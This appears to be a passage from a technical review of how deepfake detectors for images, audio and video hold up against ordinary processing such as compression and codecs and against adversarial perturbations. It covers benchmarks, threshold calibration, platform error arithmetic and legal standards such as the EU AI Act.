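Serrano and colleagues describe the Celeb-DF tests as cases where attacker and defender use different datasets, but the detectors used to compute the attacks and the detectors under test were all trained on FaceForensics++. Only the attacked test images came from Celeb-DF. The tests therefore show that protection did not carry over to unfamiliar images, but they did not cover attackers who build surrogate detectors from different training data.

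The Celeb-DF error rates also include images that the detectors would have misclassified without an attack, because the benchmark counts all errors after the attack. The classes are balanced, so guessing would give a 50% error rate. Every version had an error rate between 49% and 61%, which is close to guessing or worse, so differences of a few points between them are little evidence of differences in robustness.

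Even the low error rates on FaceForensics++ don't measure robustness to an attacker with full access to the defended detector. Serrano and colleagues call the first column a white-box setting, but they computed all the test perturbations on the original, undefended detectors, whereas such an attacker would compute new ones on the defended detector. The training images also seem to have come from attacks prepared in advance, which makes the procedure closer to augmentation with attacked images than to the min-max training described above.

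The detectors trained on PGD images had probably learned to recognise the traces PGD leaves. They misclassified almost none of the PGD test images but about 31% of those attacked with FGSM, normally the weaker method. Both attacks used the same perturbation budget, so a detector that had learned to withstand the worst change within that budget would have withstood FGSM too. Similarly, when Serrano and colleagues left one of the three attacks out of training, it succeeded on 30% to 36% of images in the first setting, compared with 1.1% on average when training included all three.

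Training on attacked images slightly improved detection on clean Celeb-DF images, raising the average AUROC from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%. On clean FaceForensics++ images, the average stayed within about one point of the original 95.4%. This suggests that training on adversarial examples can help a detector handle clean images from a new dataset, even where it doesn't help against attacks on that dataset. Serrano and colleagues did not test compression or other corruptions in the benchmark, leaving them to future work.

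### Defences and attackers who know about them

A defence can do well against old attacks only because nobody designed them to defeat it. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* presents a defence that avoids adversarial training because an attacker could adversarially train a surrogate and use it to produce new attacks. The defence adds to a detector an estimate of the image's noise, training on shuffled patches, and statistics of the image's frequencies. The most important statistic is kurtosis, which rises when a few values are much more extreme than the rest. Upsampling in a generator can produce such extremes, and attacks that change a picture's content may not remove them.

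The paper reports gains against both kinds of alteration. The defence raised the accuracy of the D³ detector from 81.9% to 97.15% on images from a generator that earlier researchers had tuned to fool other classifiers. Processing those attacked images further had little effect on average precision, a ranking score, which was 0.9795 before processing, 0.9794 after JPEG compression at quality 75 and 0.9470 after cropping. The improved detector had trained with random blur and JPEG compression, so its stability under JPEG is expected. Unlike the published version of D³, it had also trained on unattacked images from the same family as the test images, which may account for part of the gain in accuracy.

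The gain was much smaller on RAID's pixel perturbations, where average precision rose from 0.857 to 0.8725. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers attacked their own defence by making the kurtosis of fakes match that of real images. Another of their improved detectors lost about 30% of its recall, the share of fakes it catches, under this attack. The experiment covers only one detector, but it is more informative about future attackers than the tests on existing images because it targets the evidence the defence depends on.

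Fatima and colleagues randomly crop, resize and compress inputs when running their detector, then average the results. They report almost perfect rankings across their attacks, but the attacks are transformations and edits meant to hide forensic traces, much like the ones in training. An attacker who knew about the random changes could average the gradient over them, as the CW-EOT attack in Mamede and colleagues' study does.

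Khan and colleagues attacked their defended detectors directly, using PGD with full access to the detector and ten rounds, twice as many as in training. This was a standard attack, and they do not describe one designed to target AFSL's similarity terms. Mavali and colleagues report no white-box attack on their hardened detectors. RobustCLIP is public, so a forger could compute perturbations on it rather than on the ordinary detectors that served as surrogates.

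Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) have since tested the hardened-backbone approach and the kurtosis defence on generated political video in *CivicBench*, using attacks that adapt to each detector. At a perturbation budget of only 2/255, neither defence still flagged more than 28.9% of the fakes. Part of this failure is ordinary inaccuracy, since both defences were designed for still images and no published detector in the test had an AUROC above 0.781 even without an attack.

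Their own detector, Tau-Anchor, combines an adversarially trained backbone with further adversarial training on video, and it still flagged 66.8% of the fakes under the same budget. Its training also targets attacked fakes that score near the operating threshold, because those are the first to fall below it. Cakiroglu and colleagues estimate that a change of less than a tenth of a brightness level per pixel is enough to hide a typical fake from STREAM, an ordinary detector, while detectors built on the adversarially trained backbone require a change of more than five levels. They attribute most of this difference to the backbone, which supports Mavali and colleagues' choice to replace it. Tau-Anchor's main results cover accuracy and attacks, so they do not show whether the same training makes a detector more tolerant of blur or compression.

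## Do the findings hold for audio and video?

The main findings also hold for audio. Ordinary processing that listeners barely notice can ruin a detector's accuracy, and changes optimised against detectors can lower it even further. The results for video are similar but come from far fewer tests.

Speech studies usually report the equal error rate (EER) instead of AUROC. The tester adjusts the threshold until the percentage of fakes the detector misses equals the percentage of real recordings it wrongly flags. That percentage is the EER, so lower is better, and random guessing gives 50%. Like AUROC, the EER can hide a failure at the threshold a detector uses in practice, because the tester sets the EER threshold using the correct labels.

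### How handling changes a recorded voice

Most modern speech synthesisers end with a vocoder, a network that turns a description of the sound into a waveform. Vocoders leave slight irregularities in the waveform, and detectors look for them.

A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies below 4,000 Hz. Most detection datasets contain frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, so a call removes the upper half of the spectrum and any traces in it. The codec that compresses the speech for transmission then simplifies what is left. *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) reports how one detector, trained without codecs, performed on speech sent through several channels.

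| Channel | EER |
|---|---|
| No codec | 4.0% |
| G.722 (internet calls) | 5.7% |
| A-law (digital telephony) | 14.6% |
| Opus (internet calls) | 26.2% |
| Public telephone network | 32.5% |
| GSM (early mobile phones) | 41.9% |

The missing frequencies cannot be the only cause, because Opus kept the full frequency range in this test and still did more damage than A-law, which did not keep the full range. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points for the telephone network.

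Neural codecs can leave traces of synthesis in real recordings. Encodec, for example, uses one network to compress speech into a short code and another, which works much like a vocoder, to rebuild it. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) found that detectors made more errors on speech rebuilt by a codec when their training data included fakes from related synthesisers than when the codec was unfamiliar. The better a detector learns to recognise such fakes, the more likely it is to flag real speech that has passed through the same codec. This matches the image results in *REALIS*, where neural compression mostly increased false alarms.

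Background noise covers the quieter traces but leaves the rest of the signal in place. Changing the pitch shifts the traces to other frequencies. Raising a voice by two semitones multiplies every frequency by about 1.12, so a trace at 6,000 Hz moves to about 6,700 Hz. Changing the speed stretches or squeezes the timing patterns that some detectors measure. Replaying audio through a loudspeaker, like photographing a picture on a screen, combines several effects, because the speaker weakens some frequencies, the room adds echoes and a microphone records the result.

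### Ten detectors and eighteen corruptions

In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) tested ten detectors against 18 corruptions at a range of strengths. They used WaveFake, a collection of about 196 hours of synthetic speech from six vocoders. They focused on corruptions that left the audio with a score of 3 or above on ViSQOL, an automatic estimate of perceived quality that runs from 1 to 5. On clean recordings, nine detectors had an EER below 1.3%, and the tenth, RawNet2, had an EER of 5.8%.

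Most detectors tolerated noise well. Background music barely affected seven of them, even when the speech was only about three times as powerful as the music. Changes in pitch or speed greatly worsened most detectors' performance, and so did compression, especially by neural codecs.

Estimated sound quality predicted these losses poorly. An echo delayed by a tenth of a second left the estimated quality above 4, but it reduced the accuracy of Wave2Vec2 from 98.7% to 55.8% and that of HuBERT from 99.3% to 82.3%. Of the corruptions tested, echo is the most similar to loudspeaker replay, which the test did not include. The result suggests that replay could also reduce accuracy, but a real room produces many overlapping echoes, so the result does not show by how much.

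Wave2Vec2 and HuBERT are speech foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge collections of recordings. Detectors built on such models were generally more robust than detectors built from scratch, as is often true of image detectors built on CLIP, with similar exceptions. Wave2Vec2BERT was the most robust detector overall and the most robust to noise, but it was one of two detectors that did consistently worse under autotune, which moves a voice to the nearest note of a musical key.

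Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Wave2Vec2BERT on audio altered by pitch shifts, speed changes, and Opus and Encodec compression. Its accuracy improved most on compressed audio, partly because the tests also used those two codecs.

All the synthetic speech in the study derives from recordings of a single speaker, so the losses may differ for more varied voices. Detection remained poor even after Opus compression at 256 kilobits per second, which is a very high rate for speech, so compression alone is unlikely to explain the result. Another step in the conversion, such as resampling, may have contributed.

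### Codecs and adversarial filters in ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof 5, a challenge in detecting fake speech, tests detectors against both codecs and adversarial attacks. Its main evaluation set has 138,688 real and 542,086 fake recordings. Both real and fake recordings either stay uncoded or pass through one of eleven codec or telephone conditions. Four of the 16 types of fake also pass through Malafide, a filter optimised to fool a detector.

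Malafide strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, like the equaliser on a stereo. It has 1,025 settings, which the organisers chose by following the gradient of a detector called AASIST. They optimised one filter for each synthesiser and applied it unchanged to all of that synthesiser's recordings, so the attack resembles a universal perturbation. It is also an optimised degradation, because filtering is an everyday operation. Three other types of fake use only Malacopula, a filter designed to fool systems that verify a speaker's identity, so results on them are weaker evidence about attacks on detectors.

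*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports a best EER of 8.61% when teams could train only on the challenge's own data (the closed condition) and 2.59% when they could also use outside data and pretrained models (the open condition). The two baseline detectors, AASIST and RawNet2, had EERs of 29.12% and 36.04%.

The table uses the organisers' results for these baselines to compare codecs and the filter directly. It gives the EER on fakes from one synthesiser, ZMM-TTS.

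| Recordings | RawNet2 | AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| No codec, no filter | 14.5% | 8.3% |
| Codec only | 24.7% | 19.2% |
| Malafide only | 53.2% | 52.2% |
| Malafide, then codec | 59.3% | 49.1% |

Codecs added 10 or 11 points to the error, and the filter added 39 for RawNet2 and 44 for AASIST. The attack transferred to RawNet2 almost at full strength, probably because AASIST's first layers are based on RawNet2's. Attacks on image detectors also transferred best between related designs. After coding, the filter still added 35 points for RawNet2 and 30 for AASIST, so the codecs weakened the attack without removing it, as compression often did for images. The filter's effect depended on the synthesiser, though. When the fakes came from an older system that joins snippets of real speech, the filter made them easier for the baselines to detect.

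Newer detectors lose much less. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an EER of 0.76% on unfiltered ZMM-TTS fakes and 3.48% on filtered ones. Its EER for individual codecs ranged from 2.88% to 4.48%. It was trained on all seven of those codecs, none of which was neural.

### Did the same systems lead on both?

Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in a later analysis, *ASVspoof 5*. They rank systems by a detection cost that treats rejecting a real recording as about 1.9 times as bad as accepting a fake. A system that accepts every recording has a detection cost of 1.

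The winner of the closed condition was far ahead on speech processed by Encodec, with a cost of 0.35 against 0.55 for the next best system. It also did better on two types of filtered fake, one passed through Malacopula alone and the other through both Malafide and Malacopula, than on the unfiltered versions, whereas most systems did worse. But no system led in every case, and the order of the top three changed from one type of fake to another. In some cases it reversed between a Malafide-filtered type and an unfiltered one. Wang and colleagues do not calculate a correlation between codec scores and filter scores, so the question remains as open for audio as it is for images.

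In the open condition, where most of the top systems used foundation models, filtered fakes were only somewhat harder to detect than the others. The hardest type was unfiltered speech from YourTTS, an ordinary synthesiser. Encodec was still the most difficult codec, with a median cost of 0.26 among the better half of the systems. One team's results, in *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025), follow the same pattern. A Malafide-filtered type was one of the two hardest in the closed condition but much less of a problem in the open one, while a narrow-band telephone codec remained difficult.

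*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) goes further and attributes its detectors' errors entirely to real speech that had passed through codecs, reporting near-perfect accuracy on every type of fake. The paper states that only the real recordings in the test set had been through codecs, which contradicts the organisers' description. The accuracy on fakes is also weak evidence that the detectors resist the filters, because a detector that flags too many recordings as fake will catch nearly all fakes of every type. The errors on real speech do fit the idea that codecs, especially neural ones, can make real speech look synthetic.

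Systems that do well on ASVspoof 5 can do worse on other collections. When Wang and colleagues retested four of the top five open systems on older challenge data and online clips of public figures, the EER rose from 3–5% to more than 10% in all but one case. These changes in speakers, recording conditions and synthesisers raised the leading systems' EER more than the challenge's own filters and codecs did.

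### Old filters and new ones

The company Neural Defend has since reported an EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5 in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026). Its detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes made with either adversarial filter. But the organisers had optimised Malafide against AASIST, not against this detector. As with the perturbed images in RAID, the result shows resistance to a fixed set of transferred attacks, but not how the detector would perform against a new filter.

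Detectors trained on filtered speech can still perform very poorly against new filters. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) compares detectors trained on random filters with detectors trained on filters chosen to do the most harm. Under a Malafide attack, the EER was 38.8% with random-filter training and 32.3% with worst-case training. Optimising the attack for three times as many steps raised these figures to 41.8% and 36.1%, so the results from the shorter attack had overstated the robustness of both groups.

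Random filters still helped. On validation data, a detector trained with them did 23 points better than a control trained with another kind of audio augmentation and no filters. Blur and JPEG augmentation gave image detectors much less protection against pixel perturbations. One possible reason is that the random filters in training belong to the same family as the attack. The attack also has fewer values to adjust. A Malafide filter in ASVspoof 5 has about a thousand, whereas an attacker who can change each sample of a four-second recording separately has 64,000.

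An attacker does not need access to the detector either. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an attack that trains a surrogate model to imitate the target detector, then perturbs fakes to fool the surrogate. Its success rate was above 90% against leading detectors such as RawNet2 and AASIST. Another attack confines its changes to frequency bands that people can barely hear. According to the survey, lossy compression or a telephone line should weaken this attack by discarding those bands. That is plausible, but the Malafide results suggest that coding would not necessarily stop an attack that alters the audible range.

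### Video: corruptions in space and in time

Some video detectors score each frame as a still image, so the image results apply to them fairly directly. Others look for changes between frames. *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (2026) explains that generators can produce convincing single frames and still leave irregularities in motion, appearance or identity from one frame to the next.

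The common corruption test for face videos applies seven operations to FaceForensics++, each at five severities. The operations are changes in colour saturation, changes in contrast, block-shaped distortions, Gaussian noise, blur, pixelation and video compression. Khan and colleagues' adversarially trained detector, AFSL, did best under most conditions in this form of test.

Six of the seven operations process each frame separately, and only compression works across frames. A detector could therefore pass most of the test and still depend on fragile timing cues. *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) gives evidence of this weakness. It suppresses narrow bands of temporal frequency, removing fluctuations that repeat at a particular rate, such as once every four frames. Existing detectors lost much of their AUROC when certain bands were removed, while the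 paper's own detector, SpInShield, remained stable. Removing the same band from every video would be a corruption, but choosing the band that most harms a particular detector makes it an optimised degradation.

### What limits an attack on video

Video makes attacks easier in one respect, because there are more pixels to change. With a budget of 8/255, a perturbation of one 224 by 224 colour image can have a length of up to 12.2, as calculated earlier. For a clip of 16 such frames, the maximum is 48.7, four times as long.

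The need for consistency between frames takes away some of this freedom. If an attacker perturbs each frame separately, the pattern may flicker, which can give a detector a new irregularity to find. The perturbation can also partly cancel out when a detector averages frames. For example, if a perturbation of eight brightness levels changes sign at random from frame to frame and a detector averages 16 frames of a still scene, only about two levels remain on average, whereas a constant pattern would keep all eight.

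Video compression constrains attackers in a similar way. Codecs such as H.264 store a few complete frames and describe the rest as shifted pieces of neighbouring frames plus small corrections, which they round coarsely. A faint pattern that differs in every frame ends up in the corrections, and rounding can remove it. A pattern that moves with the face is easier to predict from neighbouring frames and should survive better, but the attacker then has fewer patterns to choose from. An attacker can also include compression in the search for a pattern, as image attackers do with resizing.

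Despite these constraints, ordinary video detectors were easy to fool in both Khan and colleagues' white-box tests and *CivicBench*. Adversarial training helped in both studies, as it did for image detectors.

It is much less clear how well attacks on video survive a platform's compression or transfer to unfamiliar detectors. There is too little evidence to tell whether the detectors that best withstand the seven corruptions also best withstand attacks. Khan and colleagues applied both kinds of test but compared only a few detectors.

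## Which failure matters more for a detector in use?

Ordinary degradation affects nearly every item a detector processes, including real images, so it usually causes more errors than attacks do. Attacks affect only the few items that someone has a reason to disguise, but those items may do the most harm. Which failure matters more depends on how common fakes are, how much harm each kind of error does, and whether anyone has a strong motive to get a particular item past the detector.

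### A platform with a million images a day

Suppose a platform receives a million images a day, 1% of them fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of the real images. In one scenario, compression lowers the catch rate to 85% and raises the false positive rate to 5%. In another, the images are uncompressed, but forgers adversarially perturb 100 of the fakes and all 100 escape, including 95 that the detector would have caught.

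| | Neither | Compression | 100 fakes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 9,500 | 8,500 | 9,405 |
| Fakes missed | 500 | 1,500 | 595 |
| Real images flagged | 9,900 | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| Share of fakes caught | 95.0% | 85.0% | 94.05% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 15% | 49% |

Even without compression or attacks, half the flags are wrong, because real images outnumber fakes 99 to 1. Compression triples the number of flags, from 19,400 to 58,000, and most of the additional flags are on real images. The attack would barely show in the platform's daily statistics.

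Suppose an ordinary missed fake does one unit of harm and a false alarm does a hundredth of a unit. Compression then does about 1,400 units of harm a day, from 1,000 extra missed fakes and 39,600 extra false alarms. The 95 extra fakes that escape through adversarial perturbation would do more harm only if each did more than about 15 units. If a false alarm does a tenth of a unit, that threshold rises to about 52. A fake made to swing an election or empty a company's bank account could easily exceed either threshold.

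The comparison also assumes that attacks stay rare. About 1,050 attacked fakes a day would match the 1,000 extra misses from compression, and an editing app that perturbed images automatically could produce that many. Advice on evading detectors with ordinary image processing already circulates on public websites, according to *WildFakeToolBench* (2026).

The starting catch rate of 95% is optimistic for material found online. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that at a false positive rate of 1%, its image detector caught 99.9% of the fakes in the GenImage benchmark but only 58% of fakes in the wild. Its video detector caught 24%. On the hypothetical platform, a catch rate of 58% would make 37% of the flags correct, even before any attack.

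### Why a threshold can fail while AUROC looks stable

In use, a detector's score leads to an action such as human review, a takedown or a posting ban, so *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) treats the choice of threshold as part of the evaluation. Neither AUROC nor EER shows whether the threshold in use still works.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove that EER stays the same if processing changes every score by the same strictly increasing function, for example by adding a constant. Their proof also covers AUROC. Because the order of the scores doesn't change, every combination of missed fakes and false alarms that was possible before is still possible at some threshold, but the threshold in use may now give a different combination.

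The effect at a fixed threshold is easy to calculate if the scores of real and fake images are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average fake must then score 3.97 higher than the average real image to produce the platform's original error rates.

| Effect of processing | AUROC | Fakes caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 95% | 1% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 99.8% | 74% | 0.04% |
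| Every score rises by 1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 9.2% |
| The compression in the platform example | 97.1% | 85% | 5% |

If every score rises by 1, the platform flags about 91,000 real images a day instead of 9,900, with no change in AUROC. In the last row, the scores of real and fake images have also moved closer together, so the detector is worse at telling them apart. AUROC falls by less than three points, but the share of flags that are correct falls from 49% to 15%. A new threshold could bring the false positive rate back to 1%, but the detector would then catch only 64% of the fakes.

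Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, measured how much accuracy a new threshold can recover. They changed only the threshold of nine image detectors, using 100 labelled images from each test set. At JPEG quality 90, this raised RINE's accuracy from 76.2% to 89.2%.

The correction also raised RINE's accuracy on uncompressed images, from 86.8% to 94.6%, so part of that gain is unrelated to compression. Compression lowered RINE's accuracy by 10.6 points with the default threshold and by 5.4 points with the corrected one, so the threshold accounts for about half of the loss. Under a blur of σ = 2, the correction added less than three points, which suggests that blur mostly destroyed the evidence instead of shifting the scores.

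A threshold can fail even more severely on speech. Zhou and Wang tested SSL-AASIST, a detector with an EER of 0.21% on the dataset it was built for. Its EER was 11.2% on In-the-Wild, another collection of real and fake speech, but with the threshold from the first dataset it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech and accepted only 0.3% of the fakes. The two collections differ in many ways, so compression may explain only a small part of the failure.

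Zhou and Wang also tried to correct the threshold without labels, by treating the highest-scoring quarter of the recordings as real and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake. This reduced the share of genuine speech that the detector rejected to 47.3%. On a third collection, where 96% of the recordings were fake, the same correction made the detector accept everything. A platform where 99% of the images are real would have the opposite imbalance, since both quarters would consist almost entirely of real images. Setting the threshold with labelled samples of current traffic would be safer.

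Even a well-chosen threshold may not suit every image, because the images on a platform have been through different amounts of processing. *BIAS-ID* (2026) found that a biased detector can appear to improve as compression gets stronger, with both accuracy and AUROC rising. Such tests compress the real and fake images equally. When compression varies between images, the same detector's output can depend mainly on how heavily an image was compressed rather than on whether it is real.

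### False alarms on real images

von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, tested twelve detectors on real smartphone photographs collected from the web. For most detectors they used 9,115 photographs. They set each detector's threshold twice, at its EER point, first on images from an older generator and then on images from the NTIRE challenge.

UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the photographs at the first threshold and 39.1% at the second. On the hypothetical platform, those rates would produce about 2,000 and 387,000 false alarms a day. But at the first threshold, UnivFD also caught practically none of the NTIRE fakes.

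Recalibration alone would not solve this problem. UnivFD's AUROC on the NTIRE images was 0.60, and none of the twelve detectors exceeded 0.624. No detector both ranked the NTIRE images better than chance and kept its false alarm rate in the low single digits. The detectors were tested as published, without retraining, so the results do not apply to the challenge's winning systems.

Modern phones use neural networks to remove noise and merge exposures, which might leave traces like those of an image generator. Von Stryk and Keuper tested this by comparing photographs from phones with and without heavy neural processing. Only two detectors flagged more photographs from the heavily processed group, while four flagged significantly fewer. But almost none of the photographs came from phones released after 2020, so the effect of current phones is unknown.

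An attacker can also cause a false alarm on purpose. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could perturb a copy, post it and cite the detector's verdict as proof that the photograph is fake. On the hypothetical platform, 100 such attacks would add at most 100 flags to the usual 9,900. The platform would hardly notice, but the photographer or a victim shown in the picture could lose important evidence.

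In the Chameleon part of their test, Mavali and colleagues found that HIVE, at a threshold of 0.9, labelled more attacked images as fake when the perturbation was larger. As the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255, the share of attacked real images that HIVE accepted fell from 82.0% to 69.4%, and the share of attacked fakes it caught rose from 72.0% to 82.0%. The researchers suggest that HIVE classified the stronger perturbation itself as synthetic. If so, making a real image look fake may be easier than making a fake look real, at least for some images and some detectors.

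### Tests of commercial services

Researchers have run the two kinds of test on commercial services separately, with different images and measures, so the scores in the table can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Service | Change to the images | Measure | Before | After | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE | Gaussian noise | Accuracy | 100% | 88% | Guo and colleagues |
| Illuminarty | Gaussian noise | Accuracy | 80% | 57% | Guo and colleagues |
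| HIVE | Transfer attack, 8/255 | AUROC | 98.9% | 76.6% | Mavali and colleagues |
| HIVE | RAID perturbations | Fakes caught | 60% | 44% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Sightengine | RAID perturbations | Fakes caught | 66% | 0% | Eddoubi and colleagues |

The noise affected the two kinds of error differently. HIVE missed 23% of the noisy fakes but still flagged no real images. Illuminarty missed 86% of the noisy fakes, up from 20% without noise, while its false alarms fell from 20% to zero because it labeled nearly every image real. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 51 brightness steps, far more than normal sharing would add.

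In the transfer attack, Mavali and colleagues computed perturbations on four public detectors and used them against HIVE. HIVE's AUROC remained well above 50%, but the loss was larger at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 5%, the share of fakes it caught fell from 99% to 30%. HIVE confirmed the results after the researchers reported the problem.

Before any attack, HIVE missed 40% of the fakes that Eddoubi and colleagues submitted, and the RAID perturbations raised that by 16 percentage points. HIVE missed none of the clean fakes in the test by Guo and colleagues, so the choice of images affected its catch rate more than the RAID attack did. The RAID images are small crops whose compression matches that of web photographs, so ordinary processing may explain part of the difference between the two tests, although they also used different generators.

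Each of these tests used at most 200 images per service, and the companies may have updated their detectors since. HIVE and Sightengine also did little better than guessing in the newer inpainting-exchange test described earlier.

### Incidents outside research

False alarms on genuine images have already affected public debate. In October 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that a free detector called AI or Not had labelled a photograph of a victim of the Hamas attack on Israel as AI-generated. A forensic expert found no sign that it was, but people used the detector's result to dismiss the image. The case does not establish that compression caused the false alarm.

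Evidence that optimised perturbations can defeat detectors comes mainly from research. Eddoubi and colleagues added a perturbation to a generated image, and Sightengine's verdict changed from fake with 70% confidence to real with 91% confidence. The image had already affected the stock market in 2023, years before they added the perturbation, even though people quickly exposed it as fake.

Forgers often don't need to defeat a detector, because many victims never use one. Mavali and colleagues cite FBI figures that link almost $893 million in reported losses in 2025 to complaints involving AI, including cloned voices and forged identity documents. These figures show the scale of the fraud, but not whether any of it used an optimised perturbation to get past a detector.

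The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A successful attack produces no alert. Even if someone later exposes the fake, the missed detection looks the same whether the cause was an adversarial perturbation, compression or an unfamiliar generator. Confirming an attack would usually require the unperturbed version of the fake or the attacker's tools.

### Platforms, newsrooms, identity checks and courts

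For a platform, ordinary degradation is usually the more urgent problem, because a small change in the false positive rate affects thousands of people. Reviewers can check flagged images before the platform removes them, but only if there are few enough flags. The platform can also set a lower flagging threshold for images that are spreading quickly, so that a successful attack on one of them is less likely to escape human review.

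Newsrooms and courts deal with fewer items, and they often examine an item because someone already doubts it. Suppose half of the disputed images are fake and the detector has the same error rates as on the platform. In the last row of the table, forgers have successfully attacked one in five of the fakes.

| Condition | Chance that a flagged image is fake | Chance that an unflagged image is fake |
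|---|---|---|
| Neither compression nor attack | 99.0% | 4.8% |
| Compression | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| One in five fakes attacked | 98.7% | 19.5% |

Compression weakens a flag much less here than on the platform, because fakes are much more common among disputed images. A flag remains strong evidence in all three cases. Attacks mainly make a "real" verdict less reliable, since a forger with enough at stake will make sure the detector classifies the image as real. If forgers successfully attacked all the fakes, an unflagged image would have about a 50% chance of being fake, the same as before anyone ran the detector.

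A newsroom can often find several copies of a viral image. QuAD, a method from Guillaro and colleagues, combines the detector's scores for all available copies. For each copy, it estimates the image quality and calculates how much more likely the detector's score would be for a fake than for a real image of that quality. It then adds the logarithms of these ratios, which gives well-preserved copies more influence than damaged ones. QuAD improved balanced accuracy by about 8% over a plain average. The newsroom also doesn't have to guess which copy is best preserved, which isn't always the oldest or largest.

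Several copies offer less protection against an attack. If a forger perturbed the image before first posting it, every copy descends from the attacked version, and the copies help the newsroom only if some have lost the perturbation. Copies are more useful when someone has perturbed a real photograph to discredit it, because earlier copies may be untouched.

Attackers have an unusually strong motive to defeat identity checks, because a single success can open a bank account in another person's name. They may also be able to try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will succeed. The service can limit attempts, and it often controls the camera app, which lets it reduce ordinary degradation and calibrate its detector for known conditions. Services have less control over telephone checks. If a bank's calls resembled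 the In-the-Wild recordings, the speech detector tested by Zhou and Wang could reject most genuine callers at its original threshold.

A court has more time for each item and can ask for the original file, the recording device and testimony about who handled the evidence. Both kinds of failure affect how much weight a detector's verdict deserves. An expert who reports the error rate on clean images would overstate the strength of a verdict on a heavily compressed exhibit. If one side had a motive and an opportunity to perturb the file, even an error rate for compressed images would be too low.

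### Where the law separates the two

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats the two kinds of robustness in separate paragraphs. Article 15(4) requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their operating environment. That wording fits compression and other ordinary degradation, although the paragraph does not mention them. Article 15(5) covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including through inputs designed to make a model err, which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

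The legal distinction differs slightly from the technical one. If a forger compresses a fake to hide traces of forgery without consulting a detector, the result is an ordinary corruption in the technical sense. Article 15(5) could still cover that file, because the forger designed it to cause a mistake. Optimised degradations fit the paragraph more clearly. Neither paragraph sets a maximum error rate, or a JPEG quality or perturbation budget that a system must withstand.

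Both paragraphs apply only to high-risk systems, which probably excludes most deepfake detectors. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help police evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases and systems that help judges research and interpret facts. A detector used for either purpose could count as high-risk, though the Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed police tools for detecting deepfakes separately, but the final Act does not.

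Content moderation and journalism are not on the list. The entry on remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so it probably also excludes a detector that supports such a check. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, names labelling deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks, but it sets no robustness standard for the detectors they might use.

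US federal courts have no comparable division between accidental and deliberate failures. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges deciding whether to admit scientific expert testimony may consider a method's known or potential error rate. For a deepfake detector, the parties are left to argue over whether to use the error rate for clean files, for files processed like the exhibit, or for files that someone may have attacked.

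## How should the two be tested and reported together?

Someone deciding how far to trust a detector's verdict on a file needs to know its error rate on similar files. The file may be clean, processed, attacked, or attacked and then processed. A tester can measure all four error rates by testing the detector on all four versions of every image. Mavali and colleagues' study comes closest to this design.

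### Four versions of every image

The tester collects real and fake images that the detector was not trained on. The tester keeps each original and makes three copies, one degraded, one attacked, and one attacked and then degraded. In the last copy the attack comes first because a platform processes a file after the forger uploads it. Both degraded copies must get the same processing and end in the same file format.

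| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Clean and degraded | The cost of ordinary handling |
| Clean and attacked | The cost of the attack on a file that nobody processes |
| Degraded and attacked-then-degraded | The cost of the attack on a file that a platform processes |
| Attacked and attacked-then-degraded | The net effect of processing, which damages both the perturbation and the evidence |

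Here are results for an invented detector tested on 1,000 fake and 1,000 real images. The attack pushes the detector towards labelling fakes as real and real images as fake.

| Version | Fakes caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 2% |
| Degraded | 85% | 17% |
| Attacked | 10% | 64% |
| Attacked, then degraded | 55% | 38% |

Ordinary handling lowers this detector's catch rate for fakes by 7 points. The attack lowers it by 82 points on unprocessed files and by 30 on processed ones, so processing removes more than half of the attack's effect. Forgers have no reason to perturb other people's photographs, so a platform worried only about forgers should compare the 55% catch rate for attacked fakes with the 17% of degraded real images that the detector flags, not with the 38% for perturbed real images.

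For a platform, the most damaging result may be that the detector flags 17% of real images as fake after ordinary processing, with no attacker involved. On the platform described earlier, with a million images a day and 1% of them fake, that is about 168,000 real images flagged a day, and fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. A reader who saw only the average balanced accuracy over the four rows, which is 65%, would probably attribute the errors to the attack.

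### What to report besides the four rates

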